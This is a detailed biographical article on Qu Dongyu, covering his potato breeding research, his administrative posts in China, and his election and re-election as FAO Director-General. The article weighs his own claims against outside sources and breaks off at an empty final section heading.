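# Qu Dongyu: from plant breeder to Director-General of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization

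## Education and potato research

Qu Dongyu, born in China's Hunan province in October 1963, is a potato scientist and official who has headed the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) since 1 August 2019. FAO is the United Nations' Rome-based specialised agency for food and farming. All its members meet every two years in the FAO Conference, which Beijing Review's *Qu Dongyu* (2019) describes as the agency's highest governing body. A 49-member Council governs between these meetings. The Conference elects the Director-General, who serves four years and can be re-elected once.

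Qu spent his scientific career at the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, China's national agricultural research body. He joined its Institute of Vegetables and Flowers in July 1986 and became a vice-president of the academy in December 2001. From 2008 he served in the government of Ningxia, a poor, dry region of north-west China. He became vice-minister of agriculture in June 2015. The FAO Conference elected him Director-General on 23 June 2019 and re-elected him on 2 July 2023, for a term that ends on 31 July 2027.

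### From a rice village to Wageningen

Most of the public record of Qu's early life comes from his 2019 campaign manifesto for Director-General, *Building a Dynamic FAO for a Better World*, and the CV at the end of it. Qu writes there that he was the son of a rice grower, born during a nationwide famine, and that hunger "has been engraved into my memory". Historians usually date the famine to 1959–61, so he cannot remember it, though a village child in the mid-1960s could easily have gone hungry. At 12, he writes, he heard of Yuan Longping, who bred China's hybrid rice, and decided on a career in agriculture. FAO's official biography, *Director-General QU Dongyu*, also mentions the rice-growing family, but the other details rest on his own account in the campaign text. The story is at least typical of Chinese crop scientists. Huang Sanwen, who later worked with Qu on the potato genome, traces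 his choice of career to seeing Yuan's rice double the harvest in his family's fields, according to a profile published by the Chinese Academy of Tropical Agricultural Sciences (CATAS).

Qu's degrees are better established. His CV lists a bachelor's in horticultural sciences from Hunan Agricultural University (July 1983), a master's in plant breeding and genetics from CAAS (July 1986) and a doctorate from Wageningen Agricultural University in the Netherlands (February 1996). Beijing Review lists the same three degrees and gives the same years for the bachelor's and the doctorate.

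Some biographies wrongly date Qu's doctorate to 1986. He had only just finished his master's in July of that year, and the library record of his doctoral thesis is dated 1996. The mistake probably came from hasty copying of a sentence like the one in China Vitae, an online directory of Chinese officials, which mentions both a doctorate "from Holland in 1996" and his entry into the Communist Party in 1986.

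According to his official biography, Qu added environmental science to his knowledge at Wageningen. His degree is in "Agricultural and Environmental Sciences", but his thesis is entirely about potato genetics.

### Why potatoes are hard to breed

Humans and many crops are diploid (2x), meaning they carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. The cultivated potato is tetraploid (4x), with four sets of 12. Having four copies of every gene makes the offspring of a cross very hard to predict. For a single gene that comes in four versions, *A Review of Potato Salt Tolerance* (2023) gives 10 possible kinds of gamete (pollen or egg cell) and 35 possible kinds of offspring. In a diploid, the same gene would give 4 and 10.

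The odds get worse when a breeder wants a recessive trait, which shows only if every copy of the gene is the right version. When a diploid with one right copy out of two self-pollinates, a quarter of the seedlings will show the trait. In a tetraploid with two right copies out of four, one gamete in six carries only right copies, so one seedling in 36 will show it. For three such traits at once, the odds are 1 in 64 for the diploid and 1 in 46,656 for the tetraploid. Repeated self-pollination, the usual way to make a crop breed true, also weakens potatoes badly, an effect geneticists call inbreeding depression.

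Farmers avoid these problems by planting seed tubers instead of seed. These are ordinary potatoes set aside to grow the next crop, and each is a clone of its parent, so the variety stays the same. But a clone also inherits its parent's infections, and viruses build up from one planting to the next unless growers keep going back to clean stock, so healthy seed tubers matter a lot to yields. Tubers are also bulky to store and costly to move, and each plant yields few of them. In the CATAS profile, Huang reckons that hybrid seed would multiply a thousand times faster than tubers.

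Potatoes produce seed in small green berries that form after flowering. Breeders call it true potato seed to distinguish it from seed tubers. It weighs almost nothing and does not transmit most potato viruses, but seed from an ordinary tetraploid potato produces an uneven crop because each seedling is genetically different.

### The doctoral thesis

In his thesis, *Use of unreduced gametes of diploid potato (Solanum tuberosum L.) for true potato seed production through 4x-2x crosses*, Qu tried to solve that problem. The library record lists it under Jacobsen, Ramanna and colleagues (1996), with Qu last of the four names. Evert Jacobsen was a professor at Wageningen, where he later supervised Huang as well. Table.Media's *Qu Dongyu* (2020) describes the thesis subject as new techniques in the production of potato seeds, which is accurate if "seeds" means true seeds rather than seed tubers.

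The idea was to select in diploids, where the odds of finding plants with the desired traits are better, and then transfer those traits to tetraploids in a single cross. Chromosome numbers normally prevent this. A tetraploid's egg cell carries 24 chromosomes and a diploid's pollen grain carries 12, so their offspring, with 36 chromosomes, would have an odd number of sets and be of little use for seed. In some diploid potatoes, however, the usual halving fails in some of the pollen. These "unreduced", or 2n, grains carry all 24 chromosomes, and fertilizing a tetraploid's egg with one produces a normal tetraploid potato with 48.

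So a breeder needs diploid plants that make plenty of unreduced pollen, and much of the thesis is about how plants inherit that ability. Qu and colleagues published the details in *A comparison of progeny from diallele crosses of diploid potato* (1996), in the plant-breeding journal Euphytica. They crossed five well-known diploid clones with one another in a diallel, a scheme that pairs parents systematically so that researchers can separate the effect of each parent from the effect of each pairing. They made a second population by crossing three of the five with three plants of *Solanum phureja*, a diploid relative from the Andes, and counted unreduced pollen grains in both populations.

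The parent clones behaved the same way in Europe and in China, which helps breeders who want to use them in both places. The particular pairing of parents mattered much more than the general merit of either one. Genes of all kinds accounted for about half the variation between plants (a broad-sense heritability of 0.45 to 0.53), but the part that parents pass on dependably, the narrow-sense heritability, was only 0.15 in one population and 0.20 in the other. Breeders forecast progress by multiplying the narrow-sense heritability by the margin between the chosen parents and the average plant. If the parents make 10 percentage points more unreduced pollen than average, their offspring should make 1.5 to 2 points more. Qu and colleagues estimated that two to four genes control the trait.

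Progress was slow, but repeated cycles of selection raised the frequency of unreduced pollen four-fold across the population. Qu also showed that well-chosen diploid fathers could pass useful traits, such as resistance to bacterial wilt, to tetraploid offspring. Finally, and most important for farmers, he compared the offspring of 4x-2x crosses with those of crosses between two tetraploids and those of self-pollinated tetraploids. He concluded that there were "clear indications" that breeders could produce true-seed varieties directly from 4x-2x crosses. He had shown a route to such varieties, but not yet a variety that farmers grew.

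Wageningen scientists have since learned much more about the genetics. In *Identification of two mutant JASON-RELATED genes associated with unreduced pollen production*, Clot, Vexler and colleagues (2024) found several stretches of the genome that influence unreduced pollen production, two of them with large effects. At both they found mutant versions of a gene resembling one known to affect how chromosomes line up when a cell divides to make pollen. This is consistent with Qu's estimate of a few genes and a complicated inheritance. The breeding plan has also survived, but with a different end product. According to Spudman's *Breeding breakthroughs hold promising potential*, breeders would fix the genes they want in self-pollinated diploids and then use unreduced pollen to move them into elite tetraploid clones. Huang instead wants to replace the tetraploid potato with hybrids between inbred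 diploid lines.

### Varieties and late blight

Qu did his doctorate while on the staff of the Institute of Vegetables and Flowers, where he rose from assistant researcher to full researcher. He also advanced in administration and headed the institute from 2000 to 2002.

It is hard to establish what Qu bred there. In the manifesto he writes of "the small seeds I developed" and the better harvests they promised, but he names no variety, and none appears in his official biography. The International Potato Center (2019), a research centre on whose board he sat, credits its work with Chinese scientists, not Qu himself, for more than 100 potato varieties in China, at least 35 of them in cultivation at the time. He may well have contributed to some, since a potato variety is usually developed by a team over many years. Still, the claim that he successfully bred varieties, as opposed to studying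 breeding methods, rests on his own account.

Qu is a co-author, with Xu Jianfei, Wang Jiajia and others, of *The potato R10 resistance specificity to late blight*, published in the journal Plant Breeding in 2013. Late blight led to the Irish famine of the 1840s and is still the potato's worst disease. R10 belongs to a numbered series of resistances, R1 to R11, that breeders brought into the potato from a wild Mexican relative. The numbering suggests that each resistance comes from one gene, and the study examined whether this is true of R10.

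Breeders need to know whether resistance comes from a single dominant gene or from quantitative trait loci, which are places in the genome that each shift a trait a little. If a plant has one copy of a dominant resistance gene among its four and is crossed with a susceptible plant, half the seedlings resist the disease, which makes selection easy. With quantitative trait loci, the seedlings range from weakly to strongly resistant. R10 resistance involved both, so a breeder who follows only the main gene would lose part of it. Qu is the last of nine authors, a position that in biology usually goes to the senior member of a group. He was vice-governor of Ningxia in 2013, and other people presumably did the crossing and scoring.

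### The potato genome

Late blight also shows why potato researchers wanted a genome sequence. According to the CATAS profile, when Huang arrived at Wageningen in 2000, the university had spent ten years trying to isolate resistance genes, with little success. He proposed to find them by position, following known markers through many offspring to narrow the search to a short stretch of chromosome. This took an enormous amount of work without a map of the genome.

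In 2006, 29 institutions from 14 countries formed the Potato Genome Sequencing Consortium to make that map. They began with a diploid plant called RH, but even its two sets of chromosomes were hard to assemble. Sequencing machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, which software joined where they overlapped. If a plant's two copies of a chromosome differ greatly, the software cannot easily tell two versions of one gene from two separate genes. The consortium solved this by using a plant called DM. Researchers had grown potatoes with a single set of chromosomes and then doubled it, so DM's two copies of each chromosome were identical.

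Xu, Pan and colleagues published the potato genome in Nature in 2011, in *Genome sequence and analysis of the tuber crop potato*. They assembled about 726 million of its 844 million DNA letters (86%) and found signs that the whole genome had doubled at least twice during the plant's evolution. They also predicted 39,031 protein-coding genes, which was a first estimate. *Construction of a chromosome-scale long-read reference genome assembly for potato* (2020) reports a new sequence of the same plant, made with better machines, and lists 32,917 high-confidence genes.

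The comparison of RH with DM was more revealing for breeders. According to *Revitalizing agriculture* (2024), the RH sequence covered only 55% of the DM sequence. Whole genes were present in one copy of a chromosome and missing from the other, and harmful mutations were common. Xu and colleagues took these to be a likely cause of inbreeding depression, because self-pollination brings together two damaged copies of a gene where a good copy had previously masked a bad one. The sequence did not resolve the genetics of the potatoes people grow, most of which have four sets of chromosomes. According to *Potato: from functional genomics to genetic improvement* (2024), researchers could study those properly only once machines could read much longer pieces of DNA.

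Qu's CV says he "initiated" the consortium. He did take part in the work, since he is 51st in the author list of Xu and colleagues, at the end of a group of names from his old institute that starts with Huang. The names appear to be grouped by institute, so his position is little guide to how much he did, and the list does not give roles. Some biographies call him a principal investigator, which would make him a senior member of the project but not its founder. *A Review of Potato Salt Tolerance* reports that the 29 institutions founded the consortium jointly and does not single anyone out.

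The best outside source is the International Potato Center, which calls Qu "one of the drivers" behind the consortium's establishment. The Center was congratulating its own trustee on winning a UN post and had his CV to hand, so it had good reason to be generous, yet it chose a weaker word than his. "One of the founders" looks defensible, but only Qu's own account supports "initiated", which suggests that the consortium was his idea.

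### Bench work and management

The dates help to separate Qu's research from his management. The thesis and the Euphytica paper are research, modest and competent plant genetics from his early thirties. By 2006, when the consortium formed, he was a vice-president of CAAS whose duties included international cooperation. Someone in that post can commit an academy's money and people to a foreign project, and "initiated" may mean no more than that. The CV suggests this too, since it lists the consortium under decision-making and management, next to his supervision of more than 20 national projects. When the genome paper came out in July 2011, he had been in Ningxia's government for three years.

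Qu describes his publications in similar terms, saying that as chief scientist he "led his team to publish" over 70 papers and more than 20 books. This wording doesn't show how many he wrote himself, and these papers are not enough to support the official biography's description of him as "one of the world's renowned scientists."

All the prizes on his CV date from after he left the institute. He won a first prize for scientific advance from Heilongjiang province in 2005, a place among China's top 100 young scientists in 2006, and a national award for agricultural extension, the work of getting new methods to farmers, in 2007. The World Potato Congress gave him its Industry Award in 2006 as part of a team, two years after he helped bring the congress to China. Some of these prizes may be for research from the 1990s, but the CV does not link any of them to a particular project. The last prize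 was a first prize for scientific progress from Ningxia in 2010, when he was the region's assistant governor. The University of Liège gave him an honorary doctorate in 2020, four years after giving one to his predecessor at FAO.

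## Posts in Chinese research and government

### Vice-president of the academy

Qu became a vice-president of CAAS in December 2001 and did more administration than potato research in the role. He oversaw international cooperation, planning, finance, research strategy and auditing. By his own figures, the academy has more than 40 research institutes, 20,000 staff and a budget of $1 billion a year. He answered to the academy's president, Zhai Huqu, who also headed its Communist Party group, according to China Vitae. In the winter of his appointment, Qu also took a senior course in public administration at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

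Qu was also responsible for the safety of farm products. He writes that he led the creation of China's first national institute for quality standards and testing of farm produce, and that he introduced HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Producers using this method identify the steps where contamination could get in, such as washing or cold storage, and monitor them instead of relying on tests of the finished food. Qu also says he contributed to China's law on the quality and safety of farm products. The legislature passed it in April 2006, eleven months into his secondment to a dam-building company, so he probably contributed earlier, during drafting.

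There is more outside evidence for his international work. Table.Media credits him with bringing the World Potato Congress to China for the first time, in 2004. According to the International Potato Center, he sat on the Executive Council of CGIAR, the partnership of agricultural research centres to which the Center belongs, in the early 2000s. Business Review Afrika (2019) reported that CABI, an intergovernmental organisation that works on crop pests and other farming problems, credited him with personally supporting its China office in 2002 and a joint biosafety laboratory in 2008. Like the Center, CABI was congratulating a partner, but its specific, dated claims are harder to exaggerate than general praise.

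### A year at Three Gorges

From May 2005 to May 2006 the academy lent Qu to the China Three Gorges Project Development Corporation, the state-owned company responsible for the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. He was deputy head of its human resources department. By his account, he led the team that drew up a personnel plan for 30,000 staff, with performance indicators, staff manuals and training programmes.

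Later biographies inflate this job. FAO's official biography calls him the company's "Human Resources Director", omitting "deputy". FAO's *The Directors-General*, a list of the agency's past and present heads, credits him with "top private sector management". This presumably refers to Three Gorges, the only company on his CV, but that company was state-owned and he was there on loan for a year.

### Ningxia and the rank of vice-governor

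Ningxia had 6.25 million people in 2009, according to Beijing Review's *Ningxia Party Chief* (2010). About a third of them are Hui, a mostly Chinese-speaking Muslim people. Ningxia is China's largest Hui area and the only one with the status of a province, according to the regional government's *宁夏清真产业中长期发展规划* (2014), a plan to expand its halal industry.

The Yellow River irrigates Ningxia's northern plain, but the south is dry hill country. Some southern counties were among the first in China that the central government singled out for poverty relief, according to a newsletter from Shimane University (2009) in Japan. Qu arrived in a year when summer drought damaged 400,000 hectares of crops in central and southern Ningxia and left 360,000 people short of drinking water, according to an earlier issue (Shimane University, 2008).

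Because Ningxia is an autonomous region, its governor is called the chairman. The chairman runs the government but has less power than the region's Party secretary, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of Ningxia*. Several vice-chairmen, or vice-governors, serve under the chairman, and each supervises a group of departments. In an undated China Daily list of their duties, evidently compiled around 2011, one vice-chairman had industry and tax, another had policing, religion and trade, and a third, Hao Linhai, had agriculture, water, forestry, livestock and poverty relief.

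Qu is not on the list, presumably because he was still an assistant chairman, a separate and lower rank. Li Rui, one of the vice-chairmen on the list, had spent a year as assistant chairman before his promotion in 2008, according to China Vitae.

### The conflicting dates

Biographies of Qu give different dates for his departure from CAAS, and some do not clearly distinguish the two ranks he held in Ningxia. The most detailed account other than his CV comes from the China Development Research Foundation, a state-linked body that listed him as a delegate to its 2019 forum.

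| Source | CAAS vice-president | Assistant governor | Vice-governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu (CV) | Dec 2001–May 2008 | May 2008–May 2011 | May 2011–May 2015 |
| China Development Research Foundation | Dec 2001–May 2011 | Apr 2008–May 2011 | May 2011–Jun 2015 |
| China Vitae | 2001–May 2011 | 2008–2011 | 2011–2015 |
| Beijing Review | 2001–2008 | from 2008 | "chairman" until Jun 2015 |

The Foundation's version fits best. In it, Qu went to Ningxia in the spring of 2008 and kept his title at the academy until he became vice-governor three years later. Chinese officials often take temporary postings without giving up their old jobs, and Qu had already done so at Three Gorges.

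His manifesto also supports the longer dates, although the CV printed with it does not. He writes that he worked at CAAS for 25 years. July 1986 to May 2011 is just under 25 years, while an end date of May 2008 would make it less than 22. He also says he was vice-president for eight years. That period is about six and a half years by the CV's dates and nearly nine and a half by the Foundation's, or about eight and a half without the year at Three Gorges.

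The manifesto's "seven years as Vice Governor" must cover all his time in Ningxia, three years as assistant and four as vice-governor. PotatoPro's *Top Chinese potato specialist joins World Potato Congress speaker programme* (2011) calls him vice governor in November 2011, which is consistent with a promotion that May. Beijing Review wrongly calls him chairman.

The difference in rank matters for assigning credit. For his first three years Qu was a junior member of the regional government, and Hao was responsible for agriculture for at least part of that time.

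### Potatoes, wolfberries and water

Qu writes that in Ningxia he gave priority to potatoes, wolfberries, grapes and high-quality grain, and encouraged livestock farming. He wanted farmers to earn more from dry, salty land, partly by processing their crops locally and attracting tourists. He also says he led or helped to write more than 100 policy documents, on subjects including culture, disaster prevention and women's empowerment, and helped set up small loans for rural women.

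According to Chen Yuning (陳), in *寧夏における特色優位性農業の発展の特徴と活路について*, a paper from Ningxia University, Ningxia had been concentrating on specialty crops since 2003, with four leading products and six regional ones. So Qu took over an existing policy when he became vice-governor, and expanded or promoted it.

As a potato breeder, Qu knew most about the potato programme. Potatoes were already a traditional crop in Guyuan, in the southern hills, and one of the city's four main industries, according to *Guyuan City Potato Development Superiority and Countermeasure* (Jin, 2009). The work lay in persuading farmers to try new varieties, and Table.Media describes Qu travelling from farm to farm in the mountains to do this. The effect on incomes is unclear. In October 2020 Xiji, the county best known for potatoes, was the only one in Ningxia that had not officially escaped poverty, according to China Daily's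 *'Golden eggs' bring harvest happiness to Xiji* (2020). The other poor counties had got off the list by then, but a national anti-poverty campaign had continued for five years after Qu left, and his share in the result can't be separated from it.

The figures for wolfberries, the red berries sold abroad as goji, are better. In October 2013, midway through Qu's term as vice-governor, Zhongning county had about 13,000 hectares of them. It produced over 40,000 tonnes of dried berries a year, and the whole business was worth more than 2 billion yuan, according to a promotional feature in China Trade News, *天生丽质不言惰 砥砺奋进正青春* (2013). For the whole region, China Daily (2021) reports a 2020 harvest of 260,000 tonnes of fresh berries worth 21 billion yuan. Hu and Zhao (2022), in *Resources catapult Ningxia to prosperity*, put the value for 2021 at 25 billion yuan.

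These numbers compare one county with a region, so they don't establish a tenfold rise. The weights are also closer than they seem, because it takes four or five kilograms of fresh berries to make one of dried. Zhongning's 2013 crop was already equal to some 160,000–200,000 tonnes of fresh fruit. Most of the difference in value therefore probably comes from higher prices, more processing into drinks and health products, and a broader definition of the industry. Qu's plan included processing, but China Daily dates the breakthroughs in processing to "recent years", after he had left.

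The water-saving programme is the hardest to judge. Such programmes usually rely on drip irrigation, plastic mulch or crops that need less water. Their success is easy to measure by the water used per hectare or per tonne of crop, but Qu gives neither figure. He writes only that, on his initiative, places across Ningxia "began developing" water-saving farming, along with urban forest parks and plans for restoring desert land.

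Meanwhile he stayed involved with potatoes as chair of the Potato Association of China. The organisers of the 2012 World Potato Congress in Britain invited him to speak on "Feeding China's Future". According to Potato Business' *Chinese potato expert to speak at WPC* (2011), the subject was how Chinese growers could keep up with demand from an expected 1.5 billion people by 2030.

### The Party and the move to Beijing

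The State Council, China's cabinet, announced Qu's appointment as vice-minister of agriculture on 2 July 2015 (Xinhua, *State Council appoints officials*, 2015). His CV gives the date as June, which may be when the authorities made the decision. Vice-governors and vice-ministers have the same rank in China, so Qu's rank did not change, but he gained national responsibilities.

The cabinet announces such appointments, but the Communist Party controls them. The party's organisation departments vet candidates for senior posts in ministries, provinces, research academies and large state companies, and can move people between them. In October 2021 the State Council named both a vice-minister of agriculture and a new president of CAAS in a single notice. Because one personnel system covers all these posts, Qu could go from breeding potatoes to a year at a dam company and then to helping govern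 a province, which in many countries would be separate careers.

Qu has been a Party member since 1986. Membership alone is weak evidence of his politics, since the Party had about 90 million members by 2019 and nearly all officials of his rank belong to it. His promotions are stronger evidence, because Party officials repeatedly judged him reliable enough for a bigger job, and for most of his career he depended on them for further promotion.

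### Digital farming at the ministry

As vice-minister, Qu worked on market information, digital services for farmers and foreign cooperation. He writes that he led an annual conference and report on the ten-year outlook for Chinese farming, and improved a national index of wholesale food prices. Farmers decide what to plant months before they sell it, so better price information can help them avoid all planting the crop that did well last year. He also claims to have led the creation of over 150 production areas for specialty crops, though FAO's biography puts the number at "more than 100".

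His best-known claims are about the internet. The ministry ran a programme to set up village information centres where farmers could get advice, look up prices and sell their produce online. In his CV, Qu writes that he "facilitated" more than 200,000 of them, covering 40% of China's administrative villages. That is plausible, since China had a little over half a million such villages. In his manifesto, however, he says he ensured that "every Chinese village" had coverage from the information network. If both statements refer to the same centres, the manifesto is wrong, because 60% of villages had none. He may also have been counting broadband or mobile coverage, but 40% is the safer figure for what the programme built.

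The manifesto also says that under his leadership more than 400 million Chinese farmers used their smartphones as a new "farming tool". Only about 200 million people worked in Chinese agriculture at the time. Even if "farmers" means everyone in the countryside, including small children, which Qu's own figures put at about 560 million people, seven in ten would have had to use a phone for farming. FAO's biography says more cautiously that 400 million farmers "could use" their phones this way, which is a claim about access. Private companies also did much to make this possible by selling cheap phones and building shopping platforms.

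Qu's CV includes a forecast of 1.6 trillion yuan in rural online sales for 2018, with farm products making up nearly 300 billion. By those figures, more than four-fifths of the trade would be in other goods, so the total is a better measure of rural business in general than of farmers' access to markets.

### Foreign contacts

As vice-minister, Qu widened the network he had built at the academy. When China chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2016, he led the organisation of its agriculture ministers' meeting in Xi'an. He writes that this was the first G20 meeting to propose making information technology a priority in modernising agriculture. He also attended two ministerial conferences of the World Trade Organization and took part in farm talks with the United States, Russia, Japan and the EU. The International Potato Center calls his support "instrumental" in setting up its research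 centre in Yanqing, which the Chinese government built and equipped.

Much of his work was with developing countries. Qu says he supervised the writing of China's five-year plan for international agricultural cooperation, a joint plan with Africa for modernising farming, and a paper on agriculture under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. He also helped to design South-South Cooperation projects with FAO and the World Bank, and started a ministerial forum on the subject in Changsha, the capital of his home province. Ministries usually write such papers collectively, so they are better evidence of his responsibilities than of his personal views. The work brought him into regular contact with FAO and the ministers who deal with it.

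When Qu ran for Director-General, he campaigned on much of what he had worked on in Beijing. His manifesto proposes online shops for small farmers, specialty crops for each country, and smartphones as "a new farming tool", a phrase he also uses about China. By his own count, he had visited nearly 100 countries, about half of FAO's membership.

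## The elections of 2019 and 2023 and the limit on his term

### How FAO elects its head

Only member governments can nominate a candidate for Director-General. They used to have at least a year to do so, but FAO's legal committee backed cutting this to three months, with nominations closing at least 30 days before the candidates address the Council. The cut made little difference, since four of the six nominations in one earlier election came in during the last two weeks, according to FAO's lawyers.

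Nominations for the 2019 election closed on 28 February. The candidates presented their plans and took members' questions in April, then addressed the Conference on 22 June, the day before the vote. Each country casts one vote in a secret ballot, and the winner needs more than half the votes (FAO, 2019). If no candidate reaches that threshold, members vote again.

Each member country has one vote, whatever it contributes to the budget, so the United States, long the largest contributor, has the same vote as Tuvalu. FAO (2024) counts 49 member states in Africa, 48 in Europe, 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 25 in Asia, 21 in the Near East, 16 in the South-West Pacific and two in North America. Africa, Asia and the Near East together have 95 members, while Europe and North America have 50. When 191 countries vote, as in 2019, a majority is 96.

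These regions don't vote as blocs. Asia includes Japan, and Europe includes Russia. Still, a candidate supported mainly by the big donors needs nearly half the winning votes from countries that mostly receive FAO's help, while a candidate popular in Africa and Asia can win with hardly any Western votes. FAO's past heads fit this pattern. It began with 42 members, and its first five leaders were a Briton, two Americans, an Indian and a Dutchman. As former colonies joined, the majority shifted. Since the Dutchman, Addeke Boerma, left in 1975, FAO's heads have come from Lebanon, Senegal, Brazil and China.

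### The 2019 campaign

Five governments nominated candidates to succeed José Graziano da Silva of Brazil. The candidates were Médi Moungui (Cameroon), Qu (China), Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle (France), Davit Kirvalidze (Georgia) and Ramesh Chand (India). Moungui withdrew in a letter dated 21 March. India withdrew Chand on 13 June, after months of campaigning and ten days before the vote. An unnamed FAO source told Chadwick (2019, *Chinese candidate takes FAO top job amid US concerns*) that India's prime minister seemed to have made the decision, but India's reasons remained a mystery.

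The three remaining candidates were well qualified. Geslain-Lanéelle, an agronomist, had run the European Food Safety Authority and had the EU's backing. Kirvalidze, whom the United States favoured, was a former agriculture minister. Qu was still China's vice-minister of agriculture and promised to resign from that post if he won.

Qu's manifesto drew on his work in China. At the April hearing he listed his priorities as ending hunger and poverty, tropical agriculture, farming in dry areas, digital services for the countryside and better use of land. A poor country's agriculture minister might want help with most of these.

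His rivals gave more attention to how FAO itself worked, according to *Race to lead FAO nears the finishing line* (Chadwick, 2019). Geslain-Lanéelle wanted women to hold half of the management posts, up from about a quarter. She also supported genetically modified crops and gene editing, an unusual position for an EU candidate. Kirvalidze promised a management review and an annual summit with investors. His position on e-commerce for farmers was close to Qu's.

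The United States had decided to stop Qu well before the hearings. *Outfoxed and Outgunned*, an investigation for Foreign Policy (Lynch and Gramer, 2019), reports that in mid-January the State Department official Kevin Moley told visiting American diplomats that defeating China's bid would be a key goal of US foreign policy. Before the vote, the US circulated a nonpaper, an informal diplomatic note, stating that "our primary objective is to beat the Chinese candidate". In it, the US accused the Chinese heads of three other international bodies of favouring Chinese policy, and Qu of disregarding sexual harassment and the protection of whistleblowers.

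At the April hearing, the US asked Qu how he could guarantee that he would not seek the Chinese government's authorization for his decisions. "I am a professional scientist," he replied. He added that he was "not a typical Chinese official", that he had studied in Europe, America and China, and that China had to follow the UN charter and FAO's rules.

His answer described his character and training but did not resolve the Americans' question. A scientist can take instructions from a government as easily as anyone else, and Qu owed his last three promotions to the Communist Party. His promise to resign from the ministry was more relevant, since it would at least end his formal duty to Beijing. Neither assurance could settle the matter in advance, so members would have to judge him by what he did in Rome.

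### Would a united West have won?

Qu won in the first round with 108 votes. Geslain-Lanéelle had 71 and Kirvalidze 12. Many analysts had expected him to win, according to the South China Morning Post.

The vote totals don't support the obvious explanation for the result, that the West was split. If everyone who voted for Kirvalidze had chosen Geslain-Lanéelle instead, she would have had 83 votes, still 25 behind Qu. She would also have needed 13 of Qu's voters to switch to her to win, 96 to 95.

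A joint campaign might have won those 13 votes. The American nonpaper asked members to vote for the Georgian or the French candidate, "whomever is best placed to succeed in any given round", which left undecided governments without a clear candidate to support. However, the FAO source told Chadwick that France and the EU had sent a large group of staff to Rome to lobby. Geslain-Lanéelle also already had support outside the EU, since at least 43 of her votes came from other countries even if all 28 countries then in the EU voted for her.

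India's withdrawal may have mattered more. Chand would have competed with Qu for votes in Asia and Africa, and if he had taken 13 of them from Qu, nobody would have had a majority in the first round. A second ballot would have given Qu's opponents time to bargain and unite. Qu might still have won it, because many of Chand's supporters could have gone back to him.

### The allegations against China

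Accusations that China bought or forced votes began before the election. In the week of the vote, Nature published an editorial describing China as "reported to be unabashedly leveraging its influence" and its Belt and Road investments to win support for Qu. The wording suggests that Nature was relaying other people's reports. The editorial considered all three candidates well qualified. The American nonpaper mentioned "instances of pressure during this campaign", though the passages Chadwick quotes name no government that was pressured.

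Press reports have since made more specific charges, the best documented of which concerns debt. China cancelled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt in January 2019, and Moungui withdrew two months later. No one disputes the cancellation, but there is an innocent explanation for it. China had promised in September 2018 to write off poor African countries' interest-free loans due by the end of that year. FAO's notice of the withdrawal gives no reason for it. Cameroon may have wanted to please a generous creditor, but the timing alone can't show whether there was an explicit bargain.

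Chinese officials also reportedly threatened to restrict farm imports from South American countries, including Brazil and Uruguay, unless they backed Qu. China buys a lot of the region's soya and beef, so such a threat would have alarmed them. The evidence appears to be what diplomats told journalists, and a spoken threat is hard for others to verify.

A secret ballot should make both kinds of pressure less useful, since a delegate can accept the favour and then vote for someone else. The third charge, that delegates had to photograph their completed ballots, is potentially the most serious because a photograph would let China check how they had voted. Here too, the public evidence seems to be diplomats' accounts.

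A point-by-point reply from Beijing is hard to find. Chadwick asked all three candidates for comment on the day of the vote and none responded. In his victory speech Qu thanked his "motherland" and promised to remain "impartial and neutral". According to the FAO source, China's own complaint about the campaign was that Graziano da Silva seemed to be favouring France. The French complained more loudly that he was favouring China.

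None of this proves that China bought the election, but the margin doesn't rule it out, because pressure on only 13 delegations could have decided a two-way race. Some governments surely had ordinary reasons to vote for Qu, an agricultural scientist who was offering to share how his country had greatly reduced its own hunger.

### Re-election without an opponent

Qu had two rivals at the start of the 2023 election. Iraq had nominated Hamid Khalaf Ahmed and Tajikistan had nominated Dilshod Sharifi, according to FAO (2023). Iraq withdrew its candidate on 6 March, four days after FAO announced the list, and Tajikistan withdrew its candidate on 3 April. FAO published no reasons for the withdrawals. No other government could nominate a candidate because nominations had closed on 28 February.

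No stronger country had nominated anyone by then, including the Western governments that had widely criticised Qu. They most likely held back because they expected to lose. Qu had won a majority in 2019 and had since spent four years in contact with the ministers who would instruct the voters. A government that ran a candidate against him and failed would also have to work with him for another four years. Sitting Directors-General are hard to beat in any case, and Graziano da Silva had also stood unopposed for his second term in 2015, winning 177 of 182 votes.

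Qu received 168 of 182 votes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese head of UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation re-elected*. This is a weaker endorsement than it looks, because he was the only candidate. Fourteen of the countries that voted did not support him, and about 12 more did not vote. That makes 26 at most, fewer than the 27 members of the EU alone, so at least a few Western governments must have voted for him, whatever their diplomats thought of working with him.

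### The proposal for a longer term

Two of Qu's predecessors, Edouard Saouma of Lebanon and Jacques Diouf of Senegal, each ran FAO for about 18 years. In 2009, near the end of Diouf's time, the Conference cut a Director-General's first term from six years to four and kept the single renewal of four years, which lowered the maximum from ten years to eight (FAO, 2009). The change was part of a broad reform plan that followed an independent evaluation of the agency in 2007.

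In November 2024 FAO's management proposed going back to a first term of six years and a second of four. The proposal was in a paper from the agency's legal office for the Council's meeting that December. The paper also included plans to raise the Director-General's pay, enlarge the Council and add Qu's slogan for FAO's aims, the Four Betters (better production, better nutrition, a better environment and a better life), to the preamble of FAO's constitution.

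The UN, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization all limit their heads to two five-year terms, by rule or by custom. FAO's lawyers suggested the same ten-year maximum for FAO because it is also large and has a broad mandate. Five-year terms wouldn't suit it, however, because the Conference meets only every two years and a term would often end in a year without a meeting. This is a good reason to choose an even number of years, but it doesn't rule out four-year terms, which are more common than five-year terms among the agencies on the lawyers' own list.

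The lawyers argued more convincingly that a four-year term is too short for planning. A new Director-General's strategy has to pass through 12 governing bodies, which takes at least two years, so half the term is over before the work can properly start. Qu's first term supports this, since he took office in August 2019 and FAO's new strategic framework starts in 2022. The lawyers added that a longer term would allow closer relations with members and attract better candidates.

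However, a longer first term makes it harder to remove a bad Director-General. The lawyers wrote that the balance of power would not change, since members would keep their oversight and could confirm their support at the end of the first term. But members would get that chance after six years instead of four, and between elections they would have to rely on existing committees and budget reviews.

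### Would it have applied to Qu?

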